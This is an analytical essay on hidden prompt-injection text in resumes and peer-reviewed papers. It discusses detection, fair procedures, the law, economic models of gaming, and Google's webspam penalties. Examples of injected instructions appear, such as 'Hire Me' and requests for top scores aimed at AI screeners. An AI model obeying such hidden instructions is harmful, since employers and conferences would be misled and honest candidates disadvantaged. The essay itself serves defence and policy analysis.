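The organizers had some warning that this could happen. That February, an ICML reviewer wrote on Reddit that they had been about to flag the first paper in their batch for prompt injection before they found similar instructions in all the others (*ICML: every paper in my review batch contains prompt-injection text*).

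Conferences that plant prompts can prevent this without revealing the wording by telling reviewers at the outset that some hidden text may come from the organizers, and asking them to report it rather than act on it. The warning might help a few careless reviewers avoid detection, but ICML caught hundreds even though its method was public for almost the entire review period.

### A fair procedure

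A detector should show the exact words it found and where they are, which both hireEZ detectors do. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that a bare score, such as 0.87, gives the accused nothing to rebut. If the detector identifies a sentence in white text at the bottom of page two, the author can look at it and explain how it got there.

Next, a person should open each flagged file. This would eliminate most of the errors in the hireEZ study, because a person can quickly see that supposedly hidden text is visible or that a stray word belongs to a watermark. If each check took five minutes, one recruiter could review all 878 flagged resumes in about 73 hours, which is little time for a pool of 62,029. Checking every flag would also let an employer pursue most of the 207 attempts it would miss if it acted only when the detectors agreed, without making many false accusations.

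The person should also read the hidden text, because not every hidden prompt is a request for a favorable verdict. Murray found one that instructed AI reviewers to include the phrase "methodically considered" so that the authors could detect them. Another, in a CV, was a request for a story about Shrek and Donkey. On February 14, 2026, ICML's organizers restored the exemption in their reviewer instructions for hidden prompts meant to catch AI reviewers, so a detector that flags every hidden prompt will flag some that ICML allows.

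The evaluator should then ask the author about the text. Among the authors whose prompts Lin collected, one admitted fault and another defended similar text. An author's answer can also reveal the involvement of a third party, such as a resume service or a co-author, that the file alone would not show.

A guilty applicant can blame a template too, but an employer can often check. If the hidden text came from a template, other people's resumes made from it should contain the same words, and the applicant should be able to say where the template came from. Hidden text that includes the applicant's name or refers to the particular vacancy is harder to blame on a template. A conference should also compare the author's original upload with the copy the reviewer received. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the NeurIPS prompt in the organizers' version of her own paper.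 If a reviewer had accused her, her original file would have shown that she hadn't added it.

Reviewers should keep judging the work while a suspected attempt is investigated. ICML tells reviewers who suspect prompt injection to report it and "review the rest of the paper as normal". If the accusation turns out to be false, the paper already has a fair review and is not delayed. Reporting the suspicion also leaves the decision about misconduct to people who know whether the organizers planted the prompt.

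ICLR's procedure in 2026 is a good model, although ICLR used it against invented references rather than hidden prompts. The organizers used software to look up the references in 19,525 submissions in bibliographic databases and on the web. It produced many false alarms and could, for example, flag a real paper because the submission had translated its title into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, examined the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at a flagged paper before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal.

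The organizers were even more cautious about AI-written reviews, where the evidence is weaker. They ran two detectors and notified the area chair only if both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. The area chair treated this as one sign of low quality, alongside others such as excessive brevity. Requiring both detectors to agree made sense because the organizers had more than 75,000 reviews to screen, and a person couldn't reliably tell who had written each one, unlike hidden text, which a person can usually confirm by looking at the page.

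Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend a similar progression from a request for clarification to a human investigation to a penalty, with each step requiring stronger evidence. They would never impose a penalty based on a detector's report alone. This seems right for hidden text too, except when the author admits to adding it and only the penalty remains to be decided.

An appeal is useful only if the author receives the evidence and someone new reviews the case. At a conference, the reviewer could be a program chair who took no part in the first decision. An employer filling a vacancy can't always wait for a full appeal, but it can at least give the applicant a day or two to respond before rejecting them. It can also correct its records afterward so that a mistaken flag doesn't count against the same person next time.

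Employment lawyers recommend some of these safeguards, mainly to protect employers. In Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace* (2026), Kevin Kim calls meaningful human review the most important one. He also advises employers to keep records in case someone challenges a decision, and to train recruiters to recognize hidden text. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) warns against letting AI reject applicants on its own. If an employer discovers a hidden prompt, it recommends stopping the affected process, preserving the evidence and logs, and working out what the AI recommended.

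Neither source suggests asking the applicant for an explanation. That is a serious omission, even from the employer's point of view, because an employer who doesn't send a short email to ask may reject a strong candidate who used a bad template.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, some of these steps are legal duties. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people. The regulation's preamble gives the example of online recruiting without human intervention. An employer may still automate such a decision in some cases, such as with the applicant's explicit consent, but it must then let the applicant have a person intervene, give their side, and contest the result.

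An employer whose detector automatically rejects every flagged resume would therefore need one of these exceptions and a working appeal process. Adding a recruiter who merely clicks "confirm" would not avoid the rule, because European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on that score. The same reasoning could cover a vendor that flags resumes for employers who reject every flagged applicant.

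The EU's AI Act also classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it and assign competent people to oversee it, but these duties do not apply yet.

The United States has no general federal law that entitles a rejected applicant to an explanation or a human decision, but discrimination law applies whether a person or a program rejects someone. An employer could face a claim if its detector wrongly flags applicants of some national origins more often than others. This is a realistic concern, since letters outside the English alphabet caused two of PhantomLint's three false alarms.

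Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must give an applicant a copy of an outside company's background report before rejecting them because of it, and the applicant can dispute errors in the report. It is uncertain whether a vendor's flag for hidden text counts as such a report.

Some states and cities have added their own rules. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers must notify candidates before using it. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which could help an applicant challenge a false accusation. Colorado's legislature went furthest, passing a law in 2024 that would give rejected applicants a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong information, and an appeal with human review where feasible. The legislature postponed that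 law in 2025.

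## What an attempt says about the person who made it

After an employer has checked a flag, heard the applicant's explanation, and concluded that he hid the text on purpose, it still has to decide whether the attempt makes him a worse candidate. The earlier example with 10,000 applicants assumed a likelihood ratio of one third. In practice, the ratio depends on who stands to gain by trying, and a small signaling model shows how.

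### When an attempt pays

Say that a candidate passes the screen with probability q₀ if he applies honestly, and with probability q₁ if he makes an attempt that nobody detects. The employer catches attempts with probability p and rejects everyone it catches. A candidate who tries can pass only if he escapes detection, so his overall chance is (1 − p)q₁, and the attempt pays when

(1 − p)q₁ > q₀

This is the same as p < (q₁ − q₀)/q₁. An attempt benefits the candidate as long as the probability of detection is smaller than the share of his improved chance that comes from the trick.

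A trick might raise a weak candidate's chance of being hired from 5 to 10 percent. Half of his improved chance comes from the trick, so he will try it as long as the probability of detection is below 50 percent. If the trick raises a strong candidate's chance from 50 to 55 percent, only an eleventh of her improved chance comes from it, so she will try it only if that probability is below about 9 percent. Both gain five percentage points if nobody notices, but the chance she loses if caught is ten times as large as his. If the employer catches one attempt in five, trying raises his chance from 5 to 8 percent and lowers hers from 50 to 44.

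| Detection probability | Who tries | Likelihood ratio | What a proven attempt reveals about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Everyone | 1 | Nothing |
| 9% to 50% | Only weak candidates | 0 | The candidate is weak |
| Above 50% | Nobody | Undefined | There are no attempts, so every flag is an error |

Suppose a quarter of the employer's 10,000 applicants are strong, all 10,000 attempt manipulation, and the employer catches 5 percent of them. It catches 500 people, of whom 125 are strong, the same proportion as in the whole pool. By rejecting those 125, the employer loses good candidates and learns nothing about anyone, so it would have to justify the rejections as a way of discouraging others.

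With a detection probability of 20 percent, only the 7,500 weak applicants try to manipulate the evaluator, and the employer catches 1,500 of them. Here the employer doesn't need to commit in advance to carrying out its threat, because it wouldn't want to hire the applicants it catches anyway.

Above 50 percent, no applicant attempts manipulation, so the evidence disappears again. If the detector wrongly flags one honest applicant in 400, it flags 25 of the 10,000, all of them innocent. An employer that realized this would want to ignore the flags, but if applicants expected that, they would start attempting manipulation again.

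In this model, an attempt is evidence of weakness only because the penalty makes trying risky for candidates with good prospects. If the employer merely neutralized the attempts it caught, strong and weak candidates would both try whenever the chance of detection was below 100 percent.

### Assumptions that can reverse the result

The candidates in the model know how strong they are and how often the employer catches people, and they care only about passing. Most real applicants don't behave like this. About 99 percent of the resumes in the hireEZ study contained no detected attempt, although few applicants can have expected anyone to look for one. Some had presumably never heard of the trick or doubted that it worked, and others thought it was wrong. The few who tried probably thought they would get away with it. hireEZ's two detectors agreed on about 71 percent of the known attempts, and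 a candidate in the model who knew that would not try.

Some of the other assumptions matter less. If the employer mistakenly rejected 1 percent of honest applicants, honesty would become slightly less attractive, but the strong candidate's threshold would rise only from 9 to 10 percent. The model also assumes that rejection is the only loss, so any added penalty would lower both thresholds.

The result depends most on the assumption that the trick adds the same five points to everyone's chance. Consider an army logistics officer who would be excellent at managing a company's supply chain, but whose resume uses military terms that the software doesn't recognize. She has a 10 percent chance of passing honestly. If she hides the right keywords, a recruiter will see her resume and probably like it, so her chance rises to 60 percent. A weak candidate who hides the same keywords also gets past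 the software, but the recruiter turns him down, so his chance rises only from 5 to 6 percent. His threshold is now about 17 percent and hers is about 83 percent. If the probability of detection is between those two figures, only the strong candidate tries, so an attempt is evidence of strong ability.

Strong candidates might also be better at hiding text. If the software caught only 5 percent of a skilled engineer's attempts but 60 percent of everyone else's, she would hide text and the weak candidates wouldn't, even with the original pass rates. The managers who admired Tom Oliver's white text seem to have had something like this in mind, although he hadn't hidden it well enough to fool the recruiter.

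### Manipulation by people who deserve to pass

Economists have found conditions under which an evaluator should want qualified people to manipulate its test. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, model an agent who can secretly falsify what goes into a test, as carmakers did when they programmed vehicles to run more cleanly during emissions checks. Falsifying costs the agent more the further it departs from the truth. The test's designer knows this and chooses the test in advance.

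Suppose an employer wants to hire everyone whose true score is at least 50 out of 100, and candidates are willing to fake up to 20 points to get the job. If the employer sets the pass mark at 50, everyone with a true score of 30 or more will pass, by faking if necessary. If it sets the mark at 70, candidates between 50 and 70 will fake the difference and pass, while those below 50 would have to fake more than 20 points and will give up. The employer then gets exactly the people it wanted, because the qualified candidates below 70 cheated. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification. They prove that every optimal test induces it in their main model, where quality varies continuously.

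The arrangement works less well when faking is easier. If applicants are willing to add up to 80 false points to get a job, no pass mark on the scale is high enough to keep out everyone below 50. The best the employer can do is set the mark at 100 and also pass some of the lower scorers at random, so that they don't bother to falsify. It would have to pass someone with a true score of 45 about 31 percent of the time. When faking is easier still, it may also have to reject some qualified people. If faking takes no effort, the test conveys no information, and the employer can only accept or reject everyone according to the average.

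Hidden instructions are close to that last case. A hopeless applicant can paste "this candidate is exceptionally well qualified" into a resume as easily as someone who narrowly misses the standard. Hidden skills come closer to the model, since an applicant who exaggerates slightly can bluff through an interview more easily than one who invents a career. Even then, the result depends on everyone being willing to falsify. With a plain pass mark of 70, an honest candidate who truly scores 60 fails. Cheating also harms the candidates who do it. In one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's examples, falsification can make the agent lose more than half of what he would gain from a test that nobody could manipulate.

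Their advice changes if the employer can see every falsification and can commit to rejecting everyone who falsifies. The employer can then go back to a pass mark of 50 and get exactly the people it wants. Nobody has a reason to cheat, as in the model's case with detection above 50 percent.

An employer that can't commit still gains something from detection. Perez-Richet and Skreta describe a test with a borderline grade, which is just good enough for the employer to accept. Falsifying improves a candidate's chance of a top grade, but an employer that sees he has falsified thinks less of the borderline grade and rejects him if he gets it. In a version with only two levels of quality, the best test of this sort gives the employer at least half the payoff it would get from knowing the truth, even if falsification is free.

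Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, reach a related result in a model where people can manipulate their scores or improve their qualifications. A firm that anticipates both responses raises its threshold, which pushes unqualified people toward improvement. But the firm still lets qualified people whose visible scores are too low, like the logistics officer, manipulate their scores, because it profits from accepting them.

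Manipulation can also make ratings more informative. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) analyzes firms that post anonymous praise of their own products. Consumers learn more from the forum than they would from honest opinions alone if better firms post more of this praise, and less if worse firms do. For example, honest reviewers might give a good product an average of four stars and a poor one three, with a lot of random variation. If the good firm's fake reviews add half a star and the poor firm's add a tenth, the gap grows from 1 star to 1.4, and shoppers can tell the products apart more easily.

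Better firms post more fake reviews than worse firms do when an extra review is worth more to them, after subtracting its cost. That could happen if customers who try a good product keep buying it. But economists don't agree that this is the usual pattern. In the model in *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006), firms put more effort into promoting their inferior products.

Even where consumers benefit from manipulation, firms may not. Dellarocas found that if honest opinions are precise enough, firms of every quality would be better off if nobody could manipulate the forum. Each firm has to keep manipulating it because consumers assume that every firm does and would underrate one that stopped. Job applicants could end up in the same position if detection were rare. If every resume has hidden keywords, an employer with ten interview slots still interviews ten people. The signaling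 model leaves this out because it assumes that each candidate's chances don't depend on what the others do.

Dellarocas's result depends on better firms manipulating more, but better applicants have little scope to manipulate more than poor ones when they use hidden instructions. A model that obeys a request to award ten out of ten will give a brilliant applicant and a poor one the same score, so the employer can no longer tell them apart.

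### Separating ability from willingness to game

In the signaling model, candidates differ only in how strong they are. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ in both their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can improve on it. The observer sees only the resulting action. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more from it about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

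Suppose Ana would naturally score 70 and never games her score, while Ben would naturally score 60 and readily games his. When nothing depends on the score, the employer sees 70 and 60. Once a job depends on it, Ben adds 10 points and they tie. If the job becomes twice as attractive, he adds 20 and scores higher than Ana.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) quantifies the information lost to gaming in an example where quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. When the employer gives the score full weight, the score accounts for only half of the variation in quality. Committing to a weight of 0.59 gives people less reason to game and raises that share to 74 percent.

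An employer that finds hidden text knows more than the observer in these models. It can remove the text and judge Ben on the rest of his resume, which recovers something close to his natural score. The attempt itself is then evidence of his gaming ability. It is evidence about his quality only if gaming ability and quality tend to go together, and only to the extent that it adds information beyond the visible resume.

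Frankel and Kartik give examples of a link between gaming and quality in each direction. Sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, so gaming probably goes with low quality in that case. Students from richer families tend to have both better schooling and more help preparing for tests, so in their case gaming goes with high quality. Nobody has established whether applicants who hide text in their resumes tend to be better or worse than those who don't.

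The term "gaming ability" is slightly misleading because it covers more than skill. In slides for the same project, Frankel and Kartik (2020) list skill at manipulation, the private gain from a better result, and "willingness to cheat". An employer would value these very differently. Some of Louis Taylor's clients saw skill in the white text, while Natalie Park sees a willingness to deceive. A company hiring people to test its software for security weaknesses might reasonably look for the skill.

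But the hidden text that applicants actually write shows little skill. Zhang and colleagues found that about 28 percent of the resumes with hidden instructions used simple commands such as "Hire Me", and about 60 percent combined several well-known tricks. None contained the strange-looking strings that security researchers produce by optimizing an attack against a particular model. Most of these applicants could have copied their text from a social media post.

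An attempt is also a poor measure of how willing someone is to cheat. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, studied American health insurers, which can increase their government payments by reporting diagnoses that their customers don't have. They proved that nobody can determine exactly how willing an insurer is to game the system from its reports without knowing how ill its customers are. In their example, one insurer reports a diagnosis for 10 percent of its customers when 5 percent have it, and another reports about 14 percent when 12 percent have it. The second insurer is more honest, even though it reports the higher rate.

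Chang and colleagues could still rank insurers by their willingness to game, by estimating what each would have reported about the same customers. This works because every insurer reports on thousands of people. An employer could use the method to compare resume-writing services or recruitment agencies, but a single applicant sends only one resume. Hidden text is at least proof of some gaming. But an applicant who thinks everyone does it and nobody checks needs much less willingness to cheat than one who expects to lose a career over it.

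### Who makes attempts

Zhang and colleagues broke down their results by education, experience and seniority, which gives some idea of who makes attempts. In the resumes from the matching product, the layout detector flagged 1.26 percent of applicants with master's degrees, 1.07 percent of those with bachelor's degrees and 0.56 percent of those with PhDs. The rates in the applicant-tracking systems were similar, at 1.14, 0.95 and 0.57 percent.

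Differences by experience were no larger. In the matching product, the rate peaked at 1.40 percent among people with 15 to 20 years of experience and fell to about 0.8 percent among those with more than 20. In the tracking systems, it ranged only from 0.76 to 1.08 percent. Entry-level applicants and executives both had above-average rates, while managers had the lowest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people starting out face fierce competition and that executives have a lot at stake. If so, the pattern reflects applicants' rewards for gaming more than their ability.

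The largest of the education gaps is a little more than a factor of two. Suppose applicants with PhDs are the strong candidates and those with master's degrees the weak ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.56/1.26, or 0.44. If a quarter of the pool have PhDs, the odds that a given applicant has one are 1 to 3, and a flag lowers them to about 1 to 7, which takes the probability from 25 percent to 13. That would be a substantial change, but it rests on seven flagged PhDs in one collection and five in the other. For master's and bachelor's degrees, where there are far more cases, a flag would raise the chance that an applicant has the higher degree from 50 percent to only 54.

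A candidate's degree is a poor proxy for quality. A doctorate in chemistry doesn't make someone a strong candidate for a sales job, and every degree group contains both strong and weak candidates for a given job. Comparing the groups can therefore hide a large difference in how often strong and weak candidates make attempts. Suppose that only weak candidates make attempts, and that 60 percent of PhDs and 40 percent of people with master's degrees are strong candidates for some job. If weak candidates in both groups try equally often, PhDs will make attempts two thirds as often as people with master's degrees. An employer comparing the two groups would see only a modest gap, even though every attempt came from a weak candidate.

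So the study doesn't show whether an attempt is strong or weak evidence of low ability. It also has no data on hiring decisions, which might have shown how recruiters rated the same people. It does rule out using group membership to predict who will cheat. Even among applicants with 15 to 20 years of experience, 98.6 percent of resumes were not flagged, and Zhang and colleagues warn employers not to prejudge individuals by their group.

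An employer could estimate the likelihood ratio itself. It would remove the hidden text from a few hundred flagged resumes, mix them with unflagged ones, and invite all the applicants to take the same supervised skills test, graded by people who don't know who was flagged. If 10 percent of the applicants who made attempts were strong, compared with 25 percent of the rest, the likelihood ratio would be about one third, as the earlier example assumed. The employer would have to repeat the experiment for different kinds of job, since applicants for engineering and legal posts may hide text for different reasons.

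### What courts infer from tampering

Courts face a similar question when a party to a lawsuit destroys evidence. An American judge may let the jury draw an "adverse inference" that the missing evidence would have hurt the party who destroyed it. The reasoning resembles that of the signaling model, since someone who knows a document helps his case has no reason to shred it.

Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed lost electronic information. Before then, according to Joseph (2015), in *Rule 37(e)*, the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether carelessness could justify an adverse inference, and several had held that it could. Under the new rule, a judge who finds that the loss harmed the other side may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". But the judge may allow an adverse inference only on finding that the party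 acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information. (The rule doesn't cover physical evidence.)

The committee behind the rule gave its reason in a note quoted by Logikcull, which sells software for managing legal documents: even gross negligence "does not logically support that inference". A careless person is as likely to lose helpful files as harmful ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The same reasoning applies to an applicant whose template came with hidden text. She may have been careless in not checking the file, but that is not evidence of whether she expected to fail on her merits.

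Once a judge has found intent, the other side no longer has to prove that the loss harmed it, because the finding also supports an inference of harm, as the law firm Skadden (2018) explains. According to Allman's (2024) history of the intent requirement, an earlier draft required both substantial harm and willful or bad-faith conduct.

The inference is weaker for hidden text than for shredded documents, even when the applicant acted deliberately. A company that shreds a document usually knows what it said, but an applicant who hides keywords may not know how he compares with the other candidates, and may have hidden them only because he distrusts the software. Shredding also destroys the best evidence, so the jury has to guess what it contained, while an employer that finds hidden text still has the whole resume and can interview the applicant.

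Courts may also draw an adverse inference from fabricated evidence, which is closer to a false credential in white text. But innocent people fabricate evidence too. The seventeenth-century English jurist Edward Coke recorded the case of a man suspected of murdering his niece, who had run away. When the court ordered him to produce her, he brought another girl dressed in similar clothes. The court discovered the deception, took it as a sign of guilt, and hanged him. Years later the niece returned to claim her inheritance. Her uncle had lied because he was afraid nobody would believe the truth. A qualified applicant who expects a machine to misjudge her may hide text for much the same reason.

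### Low ability and dishonesty

An attempt can be weak evidence of low ability and strong evidence of dishonesty, or the reverse. Suppose, using invented figures, that one applicant in ten would falsify records at work if it were convenient. If 4 percent of those people hide text in their resumes, compared with two thirds of a percent of everyone else, the overall rate is 1 percent and the likelihood ratio for dishonesty is 6. Finding an attempt then raises the chance that the applicant would falsify records from 10 percent to 40 percent, so most of the people caught still would not. But if strong and weak candidates are equally likely to be dishonest, the attempt is not evidence about ability.

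The content of the hidden text also matters. An employer that finds a fictitious degree has good reason to doubt the rest of the resume. A hidden instruction shows that the applicant was willing to deceive a screening program, but some people who would do that would never lie to a colleague. A hidden list of skills the applicant really has is weak evidence of dishonesty or incompetence.

Evidence of low ability is most useful early in hiring, when the employer has little else to go on. It loses most of its value once the applicant has taken a supervised test. If a programmer solves every problem with an examiner watching, the employer has no reason to rate her programming lower because of a sentence hidden in white text in her resume. She may still be dishonest, which the test doesn't measure.

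Dishonesty matters most where an employer has to take someone's word. An accountant may approve payments that nobody else checks for months. Someone who packs boxes in a supervised warehouse has fewer chances to do harm by lying. Employers could therefore reasonably respond to the same attempt in different ways, as long as their reasons come from the demands of the job and not just from annoyance.

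Reviewers of an experimental paper usually can't watch the experiment and may never see the raw data, so they depend on the authors' honesty. A hidden prompt asking for praise gives them a reason to request the data before they trust the results. If the paper instead contains a mathematical proof that a computer has checked, reviewers don't have to trust the author. They may still question whether the theorem is interesting, but the hidden prompt doesn't make it less interesting. If a conference rejects such a paper because of the prompt, it has to justify the decision by its effect on other authors, because the prompt isn't evidence against the theorem.

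## Choosing between ignoring and punishing: the record of search engines

An employer that finds white text in a resume can delete it and score the rest, or it can count the text against the applicant. Deleting it does little harm if the detector was wrong, but applicants then lose nothing by trying. Suppose hidden keywords raise a weak applicant's chance of passing the screen from 5 to 10 percent, and the employer catches 60 percent of attempts. If the employer only deletes the keywords it finds, an applicant who hides them passes 7 percent of the time, which is still better than applying honestly. If it rejects everyone it catches, he passes 4 percent of the time, which is worse. But with rejection, an innocent applicant can lose a job to a false flag, and someone can hurt another applicant by planting text in their file.

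Search engines have had to choose between ignoring and punishing manipulation since the 1990s, when website owners began hiding keywords in white text to rank higher. Google has done both, sometimes in response to the same trick.

### Penalties imposed by hand

Google's software deals with most spam, but employees can also take a "manual action", which lowers a page or a whole site in the search results or removes it. The owner can then fix the problem and send Google a reconsideration request.

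In the best-known early case, Google removed BMW's German site from its search index in February 2006. The site had "doorway pages", which are designed to rank for particular searches and send visitors elsewhere. Matt Cutts, who led Google's team against web spam, explained in *Ramping up on international webspam* that Google's software loaded one page while a visitor's browser immediately jumped to a very different one. DW's *Google Removes BMW's German Web Site From Search Index* (2006) reported that the pages repeated popular search terms, such as "new cars" and "used cars", where visitors wouldn't see them.

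BMW denied manipulating anything. According to The Irish Times' *Google removes BMW from results*, the company said its doorway page for used cars led to a page about BMW's used cars, so people found what they had searched for. An applicant who knows Python and hides the word "Python" in an application could make the same argument. Google's rule did not allow this defense, because it forbade showing search engines different content from what visitors see, even if the content was accurate.

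Cutts announced the removal on February 4 and said he expected Google to want details of who had made the pages and assurances that they wouldn't come back. BMW's site was back in the index within days. *Matt Cutts* (2006), a blog post from February 8, quotes Cutts's announcement of its return. But the site had lost the rankings that the doorway pages had gained it. Webcertain's *Matt Cutts*, a post on a marketing agency's blog, noted that the site's rankings for words such as the German for "used car" were now entirely different.

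Many owners of small sites thought BMW had been punished too lightly. In the comments under Cutts's *Recent reinclusions*, one wrote that Google had banned a free online service for five months without explaining why. Cutts replied that Google has to weigh removing spam against removing sites that many people search for by name. People who search for "BMW" want BMW's site, so banning it also punishes them. A manager who has promised to reject anyone caught cheating faces the same problem when that person is an outstanding engineer.

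Favoritism is only one possible explanation. Cutts also mentioned another carmaker, which had hidden text on the front page of its European site. Google let that site back in 28 days into a 30-day removal, when it noticed that the text was gone. BMW may have returned sooner because it fixed its site sooner. But Google's staff were also in contact with BMW, and an owner who doesn't know what is wrong can't fix it quickly.

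Two American retailers received longer penalties in 2011, both over links. Google treats a link as something like a recommendation, so companies pay for links to make their sites look popular. In February, The New York Times revealed a large number of links to J.C. Penney on sites unrelated to its products. Penney said it had not authorized or known about the links, and it fired its search marketing firm. Google lowered Penney's ranking in its results for 90 days. In Search Engine Land's *Google’s Matt Cutts Riffs On J.C. Penney, Panda Update & Other SEO*, Cutts confirmed the length, said Penney had done a lot of work to clean up, and added, "You don't want to be vindictive or punitive."

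Google penalized Overstock, an online retailer, for offering colleges student discounts in return for links from their websites. *Why Google threw Overstock in the penalty box* (Pepitone, 2011) reports that the penalty began in late February and ended about two months later. The usual penalty at the time was 30 days. Hidden text drew a fairly light penalty, and Cutts said cloaking (showing search engines and visitors different content) would bring a longer one.

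The longer penalty seems to have done less damage. Overstock said its penalty reduced revenue by 5 percent. Search Engine Watch's *JCPenney’s Google Penalty Up, So Are Profits* reported that Penney's online sales rose 6.6 percent from the year before, to $376 million. Penney had said that only 7 percent of its online traffic came from unpaid search results. The comparison is rough, because Penney's sales might have grown faster without the penalty. Danny Sullivan, who edited Search Engine Land, told Pepitone that big brands "get their wrists slapped" and are soon back. A small shop that gets most of its customers through Google might not survive the same 90-day penalty.

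### Penguin and the problem of sabotage

On April 24, 2012, Google released Penguin, an update to its ranking software that demoted sites for stuffing pages with keywords or collecting manipulative links. Google expected it to noticeably affect about 3 percent of searches in English. The demotions were automatic, so a site's owner couldn't reverse one by filing a reconsideration request. The owner had to clean up the site and wait for Google to run the update again. The longest wait lasted from October 2014 to September 2016, so a site could stay demoted for almost two years even if its owner had removed the links in the first month.

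Penguin also strengthened an old fear that competitors could sabotage a site's ranking. A site's owner controls the text on its pages, unless somebody hacks it, but anyone can link to the site. If bad links could lower a site's ranking, a company could buy a few thousand and point them at a competitor. Search marketers called this "negative SEO," after search engine optimization, the business of improving a site's ranking. Google said it worked hard to prevent such attacks. Nobody outside the company could say how often the attacks succeeded, because a site can lose its ranking for many reasons and its owner sees only the drop.

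On October 16, 2012, Google gave site owners a partial remedy, the disavow tool. An owner uploads a list of links or whole domains, and Google ignores them when it ranks the site. Google said it had built the tool mainly for owners who had made bad links themselves or hired somebody who did, and it asked them to try to get the links removed first. But owners worried about links other people had made could use it too.

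The tool let some innocent site owners avoid a penalty, but they had to notice the bad links, sort them from the good ones and list them correctly. Owners who listed too many gave up the benefit of genuine links, and those who had never heard of the tool had no protection.

On September 23, 2016, Google made Penguin part of its main ranking software. Penguin began running continuously and discounted spam links instead of demoting the whole site. This change largely removed the need for the disavow tool. If Google ignores all the bad links, a company that buys a thousand of them for a rival wastes its money, while one that buys them for itself loses the help they gave but keeps whatever ranking it has earned in other ways. Google still offers the disavow tool, though it tells owners that most sites don't need it, and its employees can still penalize a site for unnatural links.

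Ignoring bought links can hurt a site as much as penalizing it. Google warns owners that if their sites drop after an update aimed at link spam, fixing the problem may not bring an improvement. A site that ranked fifth only because of bought links won't regain that rank by removing them.

Google also seems to have become more lenient about hidden text. In 2011, hidden text could get a site penalized for a month. In January 2023, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google ignores it. Google still lists hidden text as a violation, so it has kept the option of penalizing it.

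### When ignoring an attempt is enough to deter it

Ignoring spam links can deter people from buying them, because links cost money. Say that a trick costs c, brings a gain of g if it works, and has a probability p of being caught and neutralized. It is worth trying when

(1 − p)g > c

Suppose a shop pays $1,000 a month for links that would bring in $5,000 of extra profit if Google counted them. If the chance that Google ignores them exceeds 80 percent, the shop loses money on average and should stop buying them, even without the threat of a penalty.

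Suppose hidden keywords raise an applicant's chance of passing by five percentage points. If passing is worth $2,000 to him, the trick is worth $100. Pasting the white text takes a minute, which he might value at 50 cents. The employer would have to catch more than 99.5 percent of attempts before the expected gain fell below 50 cents. The two hireEZ detectors agreed on only 71 percent of known attempts.

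An employer that copied Google's 2016 change would therefore spare innocent applicants without discouraging many guilty ones. That may not matter to an employer with a very good filter, since attempts the filter removes don't affect the decision.

Google can also act late. If it recognizes a bought link six months after counting it, the site's ranking drops then, and the buyer has benefited for only six months. An employer that discovers hidden text six months after hiring someone can't fix the mistake by recalculating the score.

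### AI answers and the European dispute

Google Search now shows AI-generated answers as well as links, and site owners try to influence those answers too. On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam policies cover them, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses." A hotel that hides a sentence telling Google's AI to recommend it therefore breaks the same policies as one that hides the words "best hotel in Lisbon" fifty times. Both risk a lower ranking or removal from the results. Because the definition covers attempts, the hidden sentence counts as spam even if it doesn't change the AI's answer.

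Google's policies allow plenty of text that visitors can't see at first, such as text behind a tab or a description for blind people's screen readers. If a site's owner keeps trying to get around the rules, for example by moving the offending pages to a new part of the site, Google may remove more of the site from its results.

Google's most contested recent penalties target a practice less clear-cut than hidden text. In March 2024 it introduced a policy against publishing other companies' material on a trusted website to make it rank higher than it could on its own. One of its examples is a page about the "best casinos" on a medical site. News publishers objected because many of them earn money from sponsored sections and product reviews that outside companies help produce. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, describes their complaint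 that Google had penalized the wrong people.

*EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim* (Berry, 2025) reported that the European Commission opened an inquiry into Google on November 13, 2025. The Commission wanted to know whether Google was giving publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, as the EU's Digital Markets Act requires, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025). A breach can cost a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. By May 2026 Google had offered to change its site reputation abuse policy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026).

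Google announced the result on August 28 in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since August 30, manual actions under this policy have had no effect on what people see in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the offending section there as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Everywhere else, Google still penalizes the section. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, a page can now rank in Berlin while being missing from results in Boston.

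Suppose a newspaper's coupon page scores 40 points for its own content and another 30 for the newspaper's reputation. Its total of 70 puts it ahead of an independent coupon page that scores 50. Separating it from the newspaper leaves it with 40, so it drops to second place, where it belongs. A penalty might have much the same effect. But if the newspaper's page scores 60 for its own content, separation leaves it in first place, while a heavy penalty pushes it far down the results, and people looking for coupons miss the best page.

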